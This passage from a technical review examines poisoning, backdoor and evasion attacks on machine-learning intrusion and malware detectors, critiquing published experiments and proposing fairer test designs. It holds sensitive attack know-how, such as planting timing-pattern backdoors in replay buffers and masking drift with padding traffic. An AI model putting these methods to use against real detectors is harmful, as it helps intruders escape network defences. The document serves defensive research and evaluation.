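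Rubinstein and colleagues proposed a replacement that chooses its directions by the median absolute deviation instead of the variance. A minority of extreme measurements hardly moves a median, so the chaff has less influence. This roughly halved the attacker's success, but the attacker still did much better than without poisoning.

### False readings in a water-treatment plant

Industrial plants are the other main setting for these tests. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, attacked an autoencoder trained on SWaT, the water-treatment dataset. Their attacker controls one sensor and aims, for example, to make a tank overflow by reporting a low water level. The plant's controller and the detector receive the same false readings. The detector retrains periodically on data that raised no alarm, and the attacker knows the model and the retraining schedule.

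Two methods generated the poisoned readings. Interpolation starts from normal readings and moves half of the remaining distance towards the planned attack. If this raises an alarm, the attacker tries a smaller step. If it doesn't, the detector retrains on the new readings and the attacker continues from there. The back-gradient method runs the training steps backwards to calculate how changing the poisoned readings would alter the trained weights. It then makes the change that most reduces the detector's error on the planned attack.

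Neither method could hide any of the ten SWaT attacks at full strength. After Kravchik and Shabtai reduced the false readings, four attacks went undetected, one of which needed no poisoning because its error was already below the alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold stopped that attack, and adding two sensors to the model stopped the other three. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such detectors are hard to manipulate.

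Later the same year, they and Battista Biggio reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021). They tested seven of the ten attacks, each with four lengths of input sequence. Interpolation succeeded in 25 of the 28 cases and the back-gradient method in 20, with between one and 39 poisoned samples.

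| | Early 2020 | With Biggio |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Ten, as recorded in the plant | Seven of the ten, simulated on normal data |
| False readings | Often far outside the normal range | Changes of at most the width of the normal range |
| Sensors in the model | Two, then four in some tests | Three or four |
| Readings per input | 2 | 2 to 30 |
| Alarm threshold | 0.2, and 0.1 in one test | 0.2, and 0.1 for three attacks |
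| Result | No success at full strength | Most attacks succeed |

Kravchik and colleagues do not discuss the earlier result, but the set-ups suggest two explanations. The first is the size of the false readings. In one recorded attack, a water level reached 1.814 on a scale where the highest value in training was 1. In the later study, the network's last layer could only produce values between −1 and 1. Both studies took their network from the same earlier design, so the network in the first study probably had this limit too. If so, its error on a reading of 1.814 would be at least 0.814, four times the alarm threshold, whatever it had learned. In the later study the normal data lay between −0.5 and 0.5, so the network could produce values outside the normal range, and poisoning could teach it to reproduce false readings there.

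This can't explain every failure, because some reduced attacks also failed once the model had four sensors. The other likely reason is that the recorded plant had reacted to the false readings, so several sensors changed at once. The simulated attacks changed only one sensor, which gave the detector fewer abnormal readings to detect.

The two studies are therefore compatible. An output limit that training cannot change protects well against extreme readings, but not against false readings within the normal range, which are enough to report a full tank as nearly empty. It is still unclear how well such poisoning would work in a running plant, where the controller would respond to every false reading during the weeks of preparation by opening valves or starting pumps. Neither experiment could include these responses because both used recorded data.

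The experiments also suggest which settings matter. On artificial signals, the number of poisoned samples an attacker needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set, as it does for a running average with a longer memory. A lower alarm threshold made poisoning slower or impossible, and on SWaT it could be reduced from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Longer input sequences usually made poisoning harder too, but lowered F1 by about two points. Running a short-input and a long-input detector side by side looked the most promising. For one attack on artificial signals, an attacker needed 8 poisoned samples against the short-input detector, 5 against the long-input one and 62 against both together. Because the longer input was easier to poison in this case, engineers should test the configuration they plan to use.

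### Causing false drift and hiding real drift

An attacker may also target the drift detector that decides when the model adapts. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) divides these attacks by how the poisoned records relate to each other.

In instance-based poisoning, the attacker plants single corrupted records, with wrong labels or altered features. These records don't form a pattern, so by this account they don't cause a false drift alarm, but they can slow down or exaggerate the model's adaptation to a real change. In concept-based poisoning, the records form a coherent group that looks like a new kind of traffic. Filters for outliers and noise miss these records because they resemble one another. The group can cause a false alarm in a stable period, or contradict the new data during real drift so that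 the model adapts in the wrong direction. If analysts label only a sample of the traffic, the group can also use up their time, even if they label every record in it correctly.

An attacker can trigger a false drift signal with very little traffic. In the earlier example of DDM after 10,000 flows with a 2% error rate, an attacker who sends every second flow can do so within about 56 flows if the classifier gets all of his flows wrong. He then supplies half of the few records that train the replacement model. He doesn't need any false labels for this, because harmless but unusual flows also count as errors when they raise alarms and analysts correctly mark them as benign.

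An attacker can also hide drift by adding trivial flows that the classifier always gets right. Suppose a real change doubles the error rate from 2% to 4%. If the attacker doubles the traffic with such flows, the measured rate stays at 2%, and a test that monitors only the overall error rate will miss the change. Doubling the traffic would be conspicuous on a network with ten million flows a day, but it might go unnoticed on one small server at night.

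Korycki and Krawczyk tested five existing drift detectors, including EDDM, on 12 data streams. Two of the streams contained intrusion data, and one of these had about seven million records of attacks by botnets (networks of hijacked devices). For instance-based poisoning, they gave 5% to 25% of the records a random wrong label. For concept-based poisoning, they inserted 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 records each. In the botnet stream, the largest concept-based attack adds 25,000 records, or 0.35%, while the smallest instance-based attack mislabels about 350,000.

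With 5% or 10% wrong labels, the classifiers got worse but remained usable. At higher rates all five drift detectors began to fail, and accuracy often fell close to that of random guessing. The researchers' own drift detector, designed to resist such data, performed better. The instance-based attack was random label noise, because nobody chose which records to corrupt. The scores also measure the accuracy of a classifier trained on the same bad records, so they don't show how much of the damage came from badly timed drift alarms.

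Engineers can separate the effects of poisoning from those of real drift with four runs: a stable stream, the same stream with planted records, a stream with real drift, and a stream with both. They count false drift signals in the stable streams and measure how many records the model needs to adapt in the drifting ones. They should also repeat the runs with adaptation switched off to see how much harm the planted records do without any drift alarm.

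### Getting past the classifier and the drift detector

If analysts inspect whatever the drift detector flags as unusual, an attacker has to evade both the detector and the classifier. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested this on malware, with models retrained from scratch. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier labelled the malicious file benign and the file was not among the 500 most drifted, which analysts would inspect by hand. Those 500 made up about 8% of the new files in the Windows dataset. None of the studies discussed here includes a comparable measurement on network traffic.

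The attacker knows a tenth of the training data, builds substitute models from it, and computes one modification that he can apply to any malicious file. The modification must leave the program working, which in the Windows data limits him to changing 17 of 2,381 features. To poison the classifier, he applies the same modification to harmless files and submits them for training. These files are correctly labeled "benign", but the retrained classifier may learn to treat the modification itself as a sign that a file is harmless, in which case the modification becomes a backdoor.

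Against the classifier alone, poisoned training gave success rates of up to 100%. But Yang and colleagues also applied the same modifications without any poisoning, and a comparison of the two sets of results shows how little the poisoning added:

| Data and size of modification | Substitute model | Success without poisoning | Success after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, small | Classifier | 77.7% | 85.5% |
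| Windows, small | Small autoencoder | 78.5% | 73.7% |
| Windows, largest | Classifier | 100% | 100% |
| Windows, largest | Small autoencoder | 95.6% | 91.3% |
| Android, small | Classifier | 72.1% | 87.8% |

The poisoned runs include 1,000 planted Windows files or 4,000 Android files. Poisoning helped the attacker much only on Android. With the largest modification, the modified files already got past a clean classifier, so a tester who looked only at the poisoned model would report a perfect backdoor even though the poisoning had contributed nothing.

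The drift detector CADE uses an autoencoder that places files of the same class close together, and flags files that lie far from the centre of every class. Larger modifications evaded the classifier more often, but beyond a certain size they also made the files unlike anything in the training data, so CADE flagged more of them and the overall success rate fell. Transcendent, also a drift detector, judges a file partly by its distance from the boundary between the classes. It was weaker against modifications tuned to the classifier, because these move a file far onto the benign side of the boundary, where it looks like a typical benign file.

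More poison could also reduce the attacker's overall success. An autoencoder has to keep the poisoned files distinct to reconstruct each one, and a small autoencoder can fit only so many near the benign centre. In one series on Windows files, the average anomaly score of files with the backdoor pattern rose from 504 to 1,016 as the number of poisoned files increased from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder and another substitute model, the score fell from 2.5 to 1.9. The largest dose may not be the most dangerous, so a poisoning test needs to include several.

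The attacker also has to meet two conflicting requirements, as he might in any system that trains on drifted records. His planted files must look unusual enough for the system to select them for training, while his later malware must look ordinary enough to avoid inspection. The experiment made the first requirement easy to meet by assuming that all the files added for retraining were his.

### Write access to the replay buffer

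An intruder who can write to the replay buffer can bypass all checks on incoming traffic. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) measured what an intruder could do with this access. They trained a transformer on eight classes of CICIDS2017 traffic (benign and seven kinds of attack) in four stages, with two classes in each. After each stage, the buffer kept a fixed percentage of the training flows from every class.

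They first measured how well the detector works without an attacker. In their main test, benign traffic appears only in the first stage, which is common in such research but unlike any real network. They also ran a version with benign traffic in every stage. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the eight classes, so a rare attack counts as much as benign traffic.

| Training method | Benign in first stage only: accuracy | Macro-F1 | Benign in every stage: accuracy | Macro-F1 |
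|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without replay | 0.0052 | 0.001 | 0.7707 | 0.354 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.0324 | 0.035 | 0.7702 | 0.349 |
| Replay, 1% of each class | 0.9949 | 0.935 | 0.9980 | 0.964 |
| Replay, 10% of each class | 0.9994 | 0.995 | 0.9989 | 0.996 |
| All data at once | 0.9997 | 0.998 | 0.9955 | 0.980 |

Without replay, the model forgot nearly everything. Its accuracy of 0.0052 is what a model would get by recognising only the two classes of the last stage, which make up 1,181 of the 227,723 test flows (0.52%). Including benign traffic in every stage raises accuracy to 0.77, but benign flows make up 77% of the test data, and the low macro-F1 confirms that the model still forgot most of what it had learned about older attacks. Replaying even 1% of the data prevents almost all of this forgetting. The differences between the best results mean little, because each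 comes from a single run, and training on all the data at once gave 0.9997 in one series and 0.9955 in the other.

#### Wrong labels in the buffer

In the first attack, the intruder changes stored labels and leaves the features alone. With a buffer of 1% and every label in it changed to a wrong class, accuracy falls to 0.0053. This is practically the same as the 0.0052 from fine-tuning without replay or an attacker. The attack therefore cancels the benefit of the buffer, and the detector forgets as it would without replay.

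The buffer's share of each update also shows how strong the attack is. These figures follow from the published class sizes:

| Update | New flows | Replayed flows, all mislabelled | Mislabelled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage | 141,943 | about 5,290 | 4% |
| Third stage | 8,240 | about 6,710 | 45% |
| Fourth stage | 3,545 | about 6,800 | 66% |

By the last update, two thirds of the training data are wrong. Benign traffic appears only in the first stage, so every benign example after that comes from the buffer with a wrong label, and no learner could recover from this. A real network supplies new benign traffic with every update, which should limit the damage, but Ariffin and colleagues did not test the attack in that setting or try changing only some of the labels. To find out how much corruption a buffer tolerates, an engineer should repeat the test with 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of the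 stored labels wrong, and include a model without replay.

#### A backdoor in the buffer

The other attack is harder to notice. The intruder overwrites timing features (the gaps between packets) of some stored flows with a fixed pattern and labels the flows benign. After the next update, he can get attack traffic past the detector by giving it the same timing. To steal the 40 megabytes, he would only have to pace the packets, without changing their content or volume.

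Accuracy stayed at 0.9992 with a 1% buffer and 0.9776 with a 10% buffer, while in six of the nine measurements, between 95% and 100% of attack flows with the pattern passed as benign. The other three measurements gave impossible shares of 150%, 199% and 220%. Ariffin and colleagues explain that they calculated the share indirectly, by subtracting a clean model's errors from the poisoned model's and dividing by the number of test flows to which they had added the pattern. In the first of these three cases, that number was only 20, so ordinary differences between the two models distorted the result. In the other two, flows from an earlier round still carried the pattern but were not included in the number.

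These leftover flows probably also explain the drop in accuracy. With the 10% buffer, the pattern went into a tenth of the test flows of three attack classes, or about 4,940 flows. The fall in accuracy from 0.9995 to 0.9776 amounts to about 4,990 additional errors. The numbers for the smaller buffers match similarly well. If this is right, the backdoor hardly affected ordinary traffic and was even harder to detect than the published accuracy suggests.

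No aggregate score in these results would reliably reveal the backdoor, so the integrity of the buffer needs its own protection. With a 1% buffer, the poisoned run had a macro-F1 of 0.968, higher than the 0.935 of the clean run with the same buffer size. Ariffin and colleagues treat the 0.968 as a faint sign of the attack because they compare it with 0.996, the score of a single clean run that they use as the reference for every buffer size.

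The measurements also lack the main control, an unpoisoned model tested on attack flows with the same timing pattern. The pattern alone may account for some of the success. A repeat of the experiment should include this control, count successes directly, and keep the flows with the pattern separate from the ordinary test data.

### Whether batch retraining escapes

Most of the detectors above learned in batches rather than record by record. Rubinstein and colleagues retrained theirs every week, Kravchik and colleagues periodically, and Yang and colleagues from scratch. This suggests that batch retraining does not make a detector immune to poisoning, and two other studies from 2026 tested ordinary batch training directly.

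Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted backdoors in a neural network trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the successor of CICIDS2017. They state that poisoning 0.001% of the training data is enough. Their figures for brute-force attacks (automated password guessing) are less dramatic at that level, but still alarming slightly above it:

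| Share of training data poisoned | Attack success rate | After removing suspect neurons and retraining briefly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

Accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97% in the tests with two poisoned features. Timing features made the most effective backdoors, as they did in the replay buffer tests. Features such as packets per second needed more poisoned data when used alone, but two of them together worked almost perfectly even at the lowest poisoning levels tested.

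The steep rise with the dose is good evidence that the poisoning had an effect, but here too, part of the weakness existed without it. When Spelter and colleagues changed one feature at a time, changing features other than the backdoor also let about 80% of attack flows pass as benign, and they note that clean models are often this sensitive. They therefore compared the suspect model with one trained on a small set of trusted data, and looked for the features whose influence differed most. This comparison, which isn't possible without trusted data, ranked the poisoned feature first or second in the cases they report. Removing the neurons that respond to that feature then suppressed most of the backdoor, though a quarter of the attacks still got through at a dose of 0.005%.

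On a network with ten million flows a day, a month of training data contains 300 million flows, and 0.005% of that is 15,000 flows, or 500 a day. An attacker could send these without attracting attention. But the backdoor works only if the planted flows are labelled "benign", and checks on the data may catch some of them. The percentage may not hold for a different network, or for a detector that learns in small updates.

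Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, studied contamination that doesn't require a clever attacker, such as attack records mistakenly left in an archive of normal operation. They trained 11 anomaly detectors on SWaT and added attack records equal to 1% to 10% of the normal training data, choosing either random records or those closest to the average normal record. In a third version, they instead added random noise to some of the normal records.

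The attack records did much more harm than the noise, which had little effect. Performance on clean data did not predict how well a detector withstood contamination. Detectors that compare a record with its nearest neighbours degraded most, which makes sense because a single stored attack record makes every similar attack look normal. Methods that summarise all the data, such as principal component analysis and isolation forests (which measure how easily random splits separate a record from the rest), stayed relatively stable, and the neural networks were in between.

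The test may exaggerate the difference. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues divided SWaT by individual records instead of whole attacks, so a contaminated training set could contain readings taken seconds before or after those in the test set. This is the worst case for a nearest-neighbour method. The results may also be too optimistic, because they set the alarm thresholds using clean, labelled data, which a plant with a contaminated archive might not have.

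The stability of principal component analysis is compatible with the *ANTIDOTE* result because the threats are different. Rubinstein and colleagues' attacker deliberately varied his traffic to turn the model in one direction, while stray attack records pull it in many directions. A detector that passes a contamination test can therefore still fail against deliberate poisoning.

### A fair comparison of the two ways to update

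None of these studies runs an incremental detector and a batch-retrained one against the same attack, so we can't tell from their success rates which is safer. The percentages also mean different things. In one study, 1% is the share of each class that the buffer stores. In another, it is the number of added attack records relative to normal ones. For a live detector, it might be a share of the day's traffic. If 500 planted flows all land in one update of 10,000, they make up 5% of that update but only 0.00017% of a month's data.

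A comparison should therefore use the same recorded stream for both detectors, in its original order, and hold these things constant:

- The planted records, in number, content and timing. Testers should report both the total and the largest share in any single update.
- The attacker's access. If he can write to the replay buffer of one detector, he should be able to write to the stored dataset of the other.
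- The labels. If the batch detector gets labels that analysts have checked for a month and the incremental one gets pseudo-labels, the test measures the value of the checking.
- The type of model and the amount of clean data it has seen before the attack.
- The false-alarm rate on clean traffic. A detector that raises ten times as many alarms will also catch more of the attacker's records.

Both detectors also need an unpoisoned twin and several runs.

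When testers measure matters as much. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor on the first day. An incremental detector might learn it on day 2 and lose it by day 9, as ordinary traffic overwrites it, while a model retrained monthly would be safe until day 30 and then vulnerable until it is replaced a month later. Batch retraining would therefore look safer in a test on day 5, but incremental learning would look safer on day 40. Testers should measure attack success every day for at least two retraining periods and count the days on which the attack works. They should also keep measuring after the attacker stops planting records, because a backdoor doesn't always fade. Ariffin and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors that entered a continually trained model during one task survived later tasks.

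## Testing whether updates help or hurt against evasion

An attacker who wants to get one theft past the detector doesn't need to poison it if he can disguise the theft well enough to fool the current model. Updates may protect the detector by making his knowledge of the model out of date. They may also help him, because any update can introduce a weakness that nobody has checked for, and because a disguised theft that passes as benign can become training data. Testing whether updates help or hurt requires attacks that a real attacker could carry out, and many published attacks don't meet that requirement.

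### Altered tables and altered traffic

The detector's input for the 40-megabyte theft is a row of numbers. If the laptop sends 1,460 bytes per packet, the row lists about 27,400 outgoing packets, a duration of 90 seconds and an average gap of 3.3 milliseconds between packets. In a feature-space attack, the experimenter edits this row directly. He might raise the average gap to 33 milliseconds, leave the other numbers unchanged and find that the detector now accepts the flow. No real flow could have these numbers, because 27,400 packets sent 33 milliseconds apart would take about 15 minutes, not 90 seconds. In a problem-space attack, the thief changes the traffic itself. When he delays his packets, the duration and transfer rate change too, and the detector may give the slow upload a higher suspicion score than the fast one.

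According to elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, most research on evading network detectors uses feature-space attacks, although outsiders normally have no access to the table. For the theft, few features can move alone:

| Feature | What the thief can do | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between packets | Delay packets | Duration, transfer rate |
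| Packet size | Send smaller packets or add padding | Packet count or total bytes |
| Total bytes | Add padding, compress the data, or split it over several flows | Packet count, duration, number of flows |
| Protocol | Switch from TCP to UDP if his software allows it | TCP flags disappear |
| Reply traffic | Change it only if he controls the server | Reply counts and timing |

elShehaby and Matrawy count reply traffic among the features that attackers can't reach. That holds for an attack on someone else's server, but a data thief usually controls the server that receives the data.

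*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) uses a program to learn such dependencies from data. The program starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each rule that a real record breaks. For example, it deletes "UDP flows never carry DNS" at the first DNS lookup over UDP, but keeps "UDP flows never carry SSH" because no record breaks it. On a version of NSL-KDD reduced to 11 features, 5,330 rules remained. One captures the fact that a connection the other side rejects transfers no data.

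They then attacked a classifier with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes every feature slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. After more than ten steps, at least 60% of the resulting records broke a rule, and in the worst case 82% did. A second attack, designed to change one feature at a time, broke the rules in at most 10% of cases after ten steps, and a repair program could fix nearly all of those. Constraints therefore stop attacks that change all the features at once much more than attacks that change one at a time. The often-quoted 34% recovery in accuracy from enforcing the rules comes from data on phishing websites, not traffic.

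A record that obeys the rules is plausible, but the attack may no longer work. Sheatsley and colleagues approximate a check for this by keeping every feature within the range seen for that type of attack. The rules can also become outdated. About 1.7% of the records in the NSL-KDD test set broke rules learned from the training set. At that rate, 170,000 flows a day would break the rules on a network with ten million. If the detector keeps learning, someone has to update the rules as well, or the test will reject new traffic that could really occur.

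### The case that updates protect

elShehaby and Matrawy argue that evasion is hard in practice and that updates make it harder. An attacker who can't see the model's verdicts has three realistic options. He can add random padding and hope. He can watch for side effects such as response times and dropped packets, which vary for many other reasons. Or he can train a substitute model on similar data and attack that, but the best example they found assumes that he has half of the target's training data. The last two options take time, and the model may have changed by the time he is ready.

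A linear detector shows how much a change in the model helps. It adds up the features, each multiplied by a weight wᵢ, and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. An attacker who may change each feature by at most ε lowers the total most by moving every feature against the sign of its weight, which gives a reduction of ε Σ|wᵢ|. If the weights then change to wᵢ′ and he uses his old changes, the reduction is

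ε Σ wᵢ′ sign(wᵢ) = (2a − 1) · ε Σ|wᵢ′|,

where a is the share of the new weights, measured by absolute size, that kept their old sign. If 90% kept it, the old attack still has 80% of the strength of a new one. It loses all its strength only if half of the weight changes sign. A detector can thus update thousands of times a day and give little protection if the updates barely change the direction of its weights.

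The experiment used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which is divided into days. elShehaby and Matrawy trained a small neural network, a convolutional network and a linear support vector machine (SVM), and retrained each one daily for three days on a random sample of all the data so far. The attacker had complete knowledge of the first day's model and used it to attack on that day and each of the next two. The table shows the results for PGD. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy and precision, which imply that half of the test flows were attacks.

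| Model | Missed attacks: same day | One day later | Two days later | False alarms: same day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 50% | 10% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| Convolutional network | 8% | 3% | 2% | 75% |
| Linear SVM | 100% | 0% | 0% | 70% |

Without an evasion attack, all three models detected nearly all intrusions. An attacker's knowledge of the old model clearly became much less useful after one retraining, although the neural network missed slightly more intrusions on the third day than on the second. Two other gradient-based attacks gave similar results.

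The convolutional network's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 58.4%, but mostly because of false alarms. elShehaby and Matrawy altered every flow in the test set, including benign ones, whereas a real attacker has no control over other users' traffic. Measured by missed attacks, the model performed fairly well even on the first day. The SVM's recovery is almost too good, because its scores returned exactly to their values before the attack on both later days and for all three attacks. This is surprising for a linear model whose training data overlapped from day to day.

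The main gap in the experiment is that nobody attacked the retrained models using up-to-date knowledge of them. It therefore measures how quickly stolen knowledge becomes outdated, but not whether the new model is harder to evade than the old one. The attacks also changed feature tables, which elShehaby and Matrawy chose in order to give the attacker every advantage. The models trained in daily batches, so stolen knowledge may become outdated at a quite different rate in a detector that makes small updates all day.

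An attacker may also be able to keep up with the detector's updates. Kloft and Laskov's attacker could calculate nearly the same centre as the detector by listening to the same traffic. Anomaly detectors that learn without labels are particularly easy to copy this way, because an intruder inside the network needs only the traffic. The attacker can also leave a safety margin. If yesterday's model accepted uploads of up to 20 megabytes, he can send 15, and the attack still works unless the limit has fallen below 15.

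Random padding doesn't depend on knowledge of the model, so elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to have little effect on it. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024), in *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, tested this kind of attack on network detectors by adding between 1 and 100 random bytes to real packets. Perturbations lowered the detection rate under drift, but some worked against the attacker. Padding is easy but unreliable, which may be good enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

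### How an update can help the attacker

An updated model may miss some attacks that it used to catch. elShehaby and Matrawy mention these "negative flips" as a limit of their own argument. Average scores can hide them. If the old and new models each catch 950 of 1,000 disguised attacks, the new one may miss 40 that the old one caught and catch 40 that the old one missed. An attacker who tries the same disguises every day will eventually benefit from such a flip, without knowing anything about the model. Testers therefore have to compare the two models' classifications record by record.

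If the detector trains on its own predictions, a successful evasion can also poison it, which is the more serious problem. The damage from one disguised theft depends on the model.

When a neural network that outputs a probability p for "benign" trains on a record with that label, the update pushes p towards 1 with a strength proportional to 1 − p. That factor is 0.01 for a routine backup with p = 0.99 and 0.45 for a theft that barely passed with p = 0.55. One such evasion can therefore affect the model about as much as 45 routine flows, mostly in how it scores flows that resemble the theft. The next theft can then be slightly bolder, and the thief has started to poison the detector, perhaps without intending to. A high confidence threshold for benign pseudo-labels, like the one in ADAPT, would keep this record out of training.

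A Hoeffding tree reacts differently, because the disguised theft lands in a leaf that already predicts "benign". Learning from that record changes no prediction but makes the mistake harder to correct. If the leaf holds 300 benign records, 301 malicious ones would reverse its prediction. After 200 successful thefts are added to the leaf as benign, it would take 501.

Ariffin and colleagues point out that a replay buffer prolongs the effect of a mislabelled theft. If the buffer holds 10,000 records and each update draws 1,000 of them at random, the record of that theft is used in one update in ten on average. With an update every minute, the detector trains on it about 144 times a day.

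Updates help against evasion when the evasive records are labeled correctly. If analysts find the disguised theft before the model trains on it, the detector gets a valuable example of the attack it missed. Whether updates help therefore depends partly on who labels these records and how fast.

### Android malware over thirteen years

The most detailed comparisons of updated and unchanged models come from malware detection, where researchers have dated samples covering many years. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) uses Android apps from 2008 to 2020, run on both emulators (simulated phones) and real devices. It compares seven types of classifier trained once, on a single year of data, with the same types retrained each year on all data so far. One further set-up retrains on only the latest three years, and another on a small sample of the whole history.

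The attacker trained a simple substitute model on the same data as the target detector, found input changes that fooled the substitute, and applied them to the detector. Each time the detector was retrained, the attacker also trained a new substitute, so his knowledge stayed up to date. This study therefore covers the case that elShehaby and Matrawy left out.

These are the results for static features (the permissions and other declarations in an app), where the attack changed four or five features on average:

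| Test data | Training data | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | One year, never updated | 80.7% | 49.8% | 22.2% |
| Emulator | All years so far | 82.7% | 56.3% | 25.6% |
| Emulator | Latest three years | 80.7% | 50.8% | 29.8% |
| Real devices | One year, never updated | 86.1% | 59.6% | 18.2% |
| Real devices | All years so far | 87.4% | 61.5% | 23.6% |
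| Real devices | Latest three years | 86.0% | 53.0% | 27.8% |

The attack success rate here is the share of correct verdicts that the attack reversed, for harmless apps as well as malware. Every retrained set-up had a higher attack success rate than the unchanged models, both with static features and with features recorded while the apps ran. This contradicts the study's conclusion that retraining reduces attack success. With static features, accuracy under attack improved when the models retrained on all years. With the recorded features, it fell from 72.8% to 57.2% on emulators and from 77.3% to 66.6% on real devices, largely because the retrained models were less accurate even without an attack.

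The two measures aren't very consistent with each other. If a model is right on 80.7% of apps and an attack reverses 22.2% of those verdicts, it should still be right on at least 62.8%, but the published figure is 49.8%. The published figures summarise many years and classifiers, so they need not multiply exactly, but with a gap this large, small differences aren't very reliable.

With static features, models trained on only three years of data did worse under attack than models trained on the full history, by 8.5 percentage points on real devices. The small sample of the whole history reached 64.2%, more than either, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. With the recorded features, the three-year models did slightly better, by 3.2 points on emulators and 0.9 on real devices. Keeping only a short history may therefore make an incremental detector somewhat easier to evade,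 but apparently not with every kind of feature.

Never updating also hurts. The unchanged models' accuracy under attack fell further as the number of years between training and testing grew, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.76. But the attacks only edited feature tables, and nobody built apps to check whether they would run. The experiments also retrained models yearly, so they can't show what happens between updates that are minutes apart.

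### When evasive malware enters training

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) examined separately whether regular updates make a detector harder to evade and whether it learns from the evasions, two questions that most experiments mix. They tested 12 existing malware detectors and several of their own on 224,965 Android apps from Google Play. Each detector trained on apps from 2021, then learned every month from 400 newly labelled apps, mostly those it was least certain about. The results cover 30 months from July 2022.

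The strongest attacker knows everything about the current model. He adds up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to a malicious one, each time choosing the piece that lowers the app's malware score most. He never removes anything, so the malicious part should keep working. However, the experiment calculated how the added code would change the features instead of running every modified app.

In one series, the modified apps never entered training. In another, they replaced the original malware in the monthly updates, with correct labels.

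| Detector | F1 without attack | F1 under attack: kept out of training | F1 under attack: used in training | Attack success: kept out | Attack success: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (linear) | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest | 38.3% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 100% | 79.6% |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 37.5% | 0.0% | 17.4% | 100% | 55.4% |
| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 43.6% | 0.0% | 32.3% | 100% | 26.0% |
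| MalSets | 38.4% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 0% | 0% |

Monthly updates on ordinary apps gave the first four detectors no protection against an attacker who kept up with the updates. Learning from correctly labelled evasions helped some detectors a lot but did not help Drebin. Even DRMD, the best of these four, had an F1 11 points lower under attack than without one.

The two attack success rates are not quite comparable, because one averages monthly rates and the other pools all months. Both also count only malware that the detector would have caught without the disguise, so a detector that catches less undisguised malware can have a lower rate. The F1 scores don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

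Herzog and colleagues also let the attacker continue until the detector was so confident in its wrong verdict that the app would probably not reach an analyst. This helped the attacker against HCC, another neural detector, whose F1 fell from 7.2% to 2.8%, but not against DRMD, whose F1 rose slightly to 34.1%.

MalSets, their own design, avoids the problem. It converts each of an app's features into a list of 200 non-negative numbers and keeps the highest value in each position. The score is a weighted sum of these values, and the weights can't be negative, so adding a feature can't lower the score. No update can change this, because it follows from the structure of the model. Restricting the weights lowers F1 by about a fifth from the 48.1% that the same design reaches without the restriction, and MalSets doesn't protect against poisoning.

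The guarantee wouldn't carry over directly to flows. Padding raises the byte count but can lower the average packet size, and splitting the theft into two uploads makes each one smaller without the attacker adding anything.

The labels were correct in all these tests. An app that the analysts missed didn't enter training, whereas a detector that labels its own data would have learned it as harmless. The experiment therefore shows how much correct labels can help, but not how badly a detector can deteriorate without them.

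### Attackers who learn from each update

*Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Rivas and Piplai, 2026), an AAAI symposium paper, returns to network data. Its attackers are programs that learn by trial and error to alter malicious packets from CICIDS2017. Each gets one reward for fooling the classifier and another for making changes unlike those of the other attackers. After every attack, a defending program chooses whether to update the classifier through online learning, continual learning, analysts' labels or pseudo-labels. The next attacker then trains against the updated classifier.

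| Attacker | Accuracy before the attack | After the attack | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99.0% | 89.0% | 98.5% |
| Second | 96.2% | 34.8% | 92.2% |
| Third | 99.5% | 7.4% | 88.0% |
| Fourth | 94.5% | 4.3% | 92.4% |

Rivas and Piplai conclude that retraining repairs known weaknesses but leaves the classifier open to new strategies. Their figures show that recovery after an update is a poor guide to accuracy under the next attack, but they don't establish that accuracy fell because the attackers varied. When one attacker attacked three times in a row, with an update after each attack, accuracy fell to 88.8%, 31.5% and 4.8%, almost the same sequence as with different attackers.

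The test data may explain part of the pattern. Accuracy after the third attack was exactly 7.40% in three separate runs, although the largest change the attacker could make to a feature was 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25 respectively. That figure would fit two correct verdicts out of 27, so the result may depend more on a small batch of records than on the attacker. The experiment also lacks a classifier that never updates, so it can't show whether the updates opened new gaps or the later attackers would have succeeded anyway. And the attackers changed values in the list of 1,825 numbers that represents each packet, with no check that the packets would still work.

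*NetGuise* (2026) supports the general point with a different kind of traffic classifier. The system disguises connections to get them past internet censors. After a censor's classifier had trained on these disguised flows, NetGuise was retrained and found new disguises, so training on the earlier examples had not taught the classifier to detect every similar disguise.

### Runs that separate the effects

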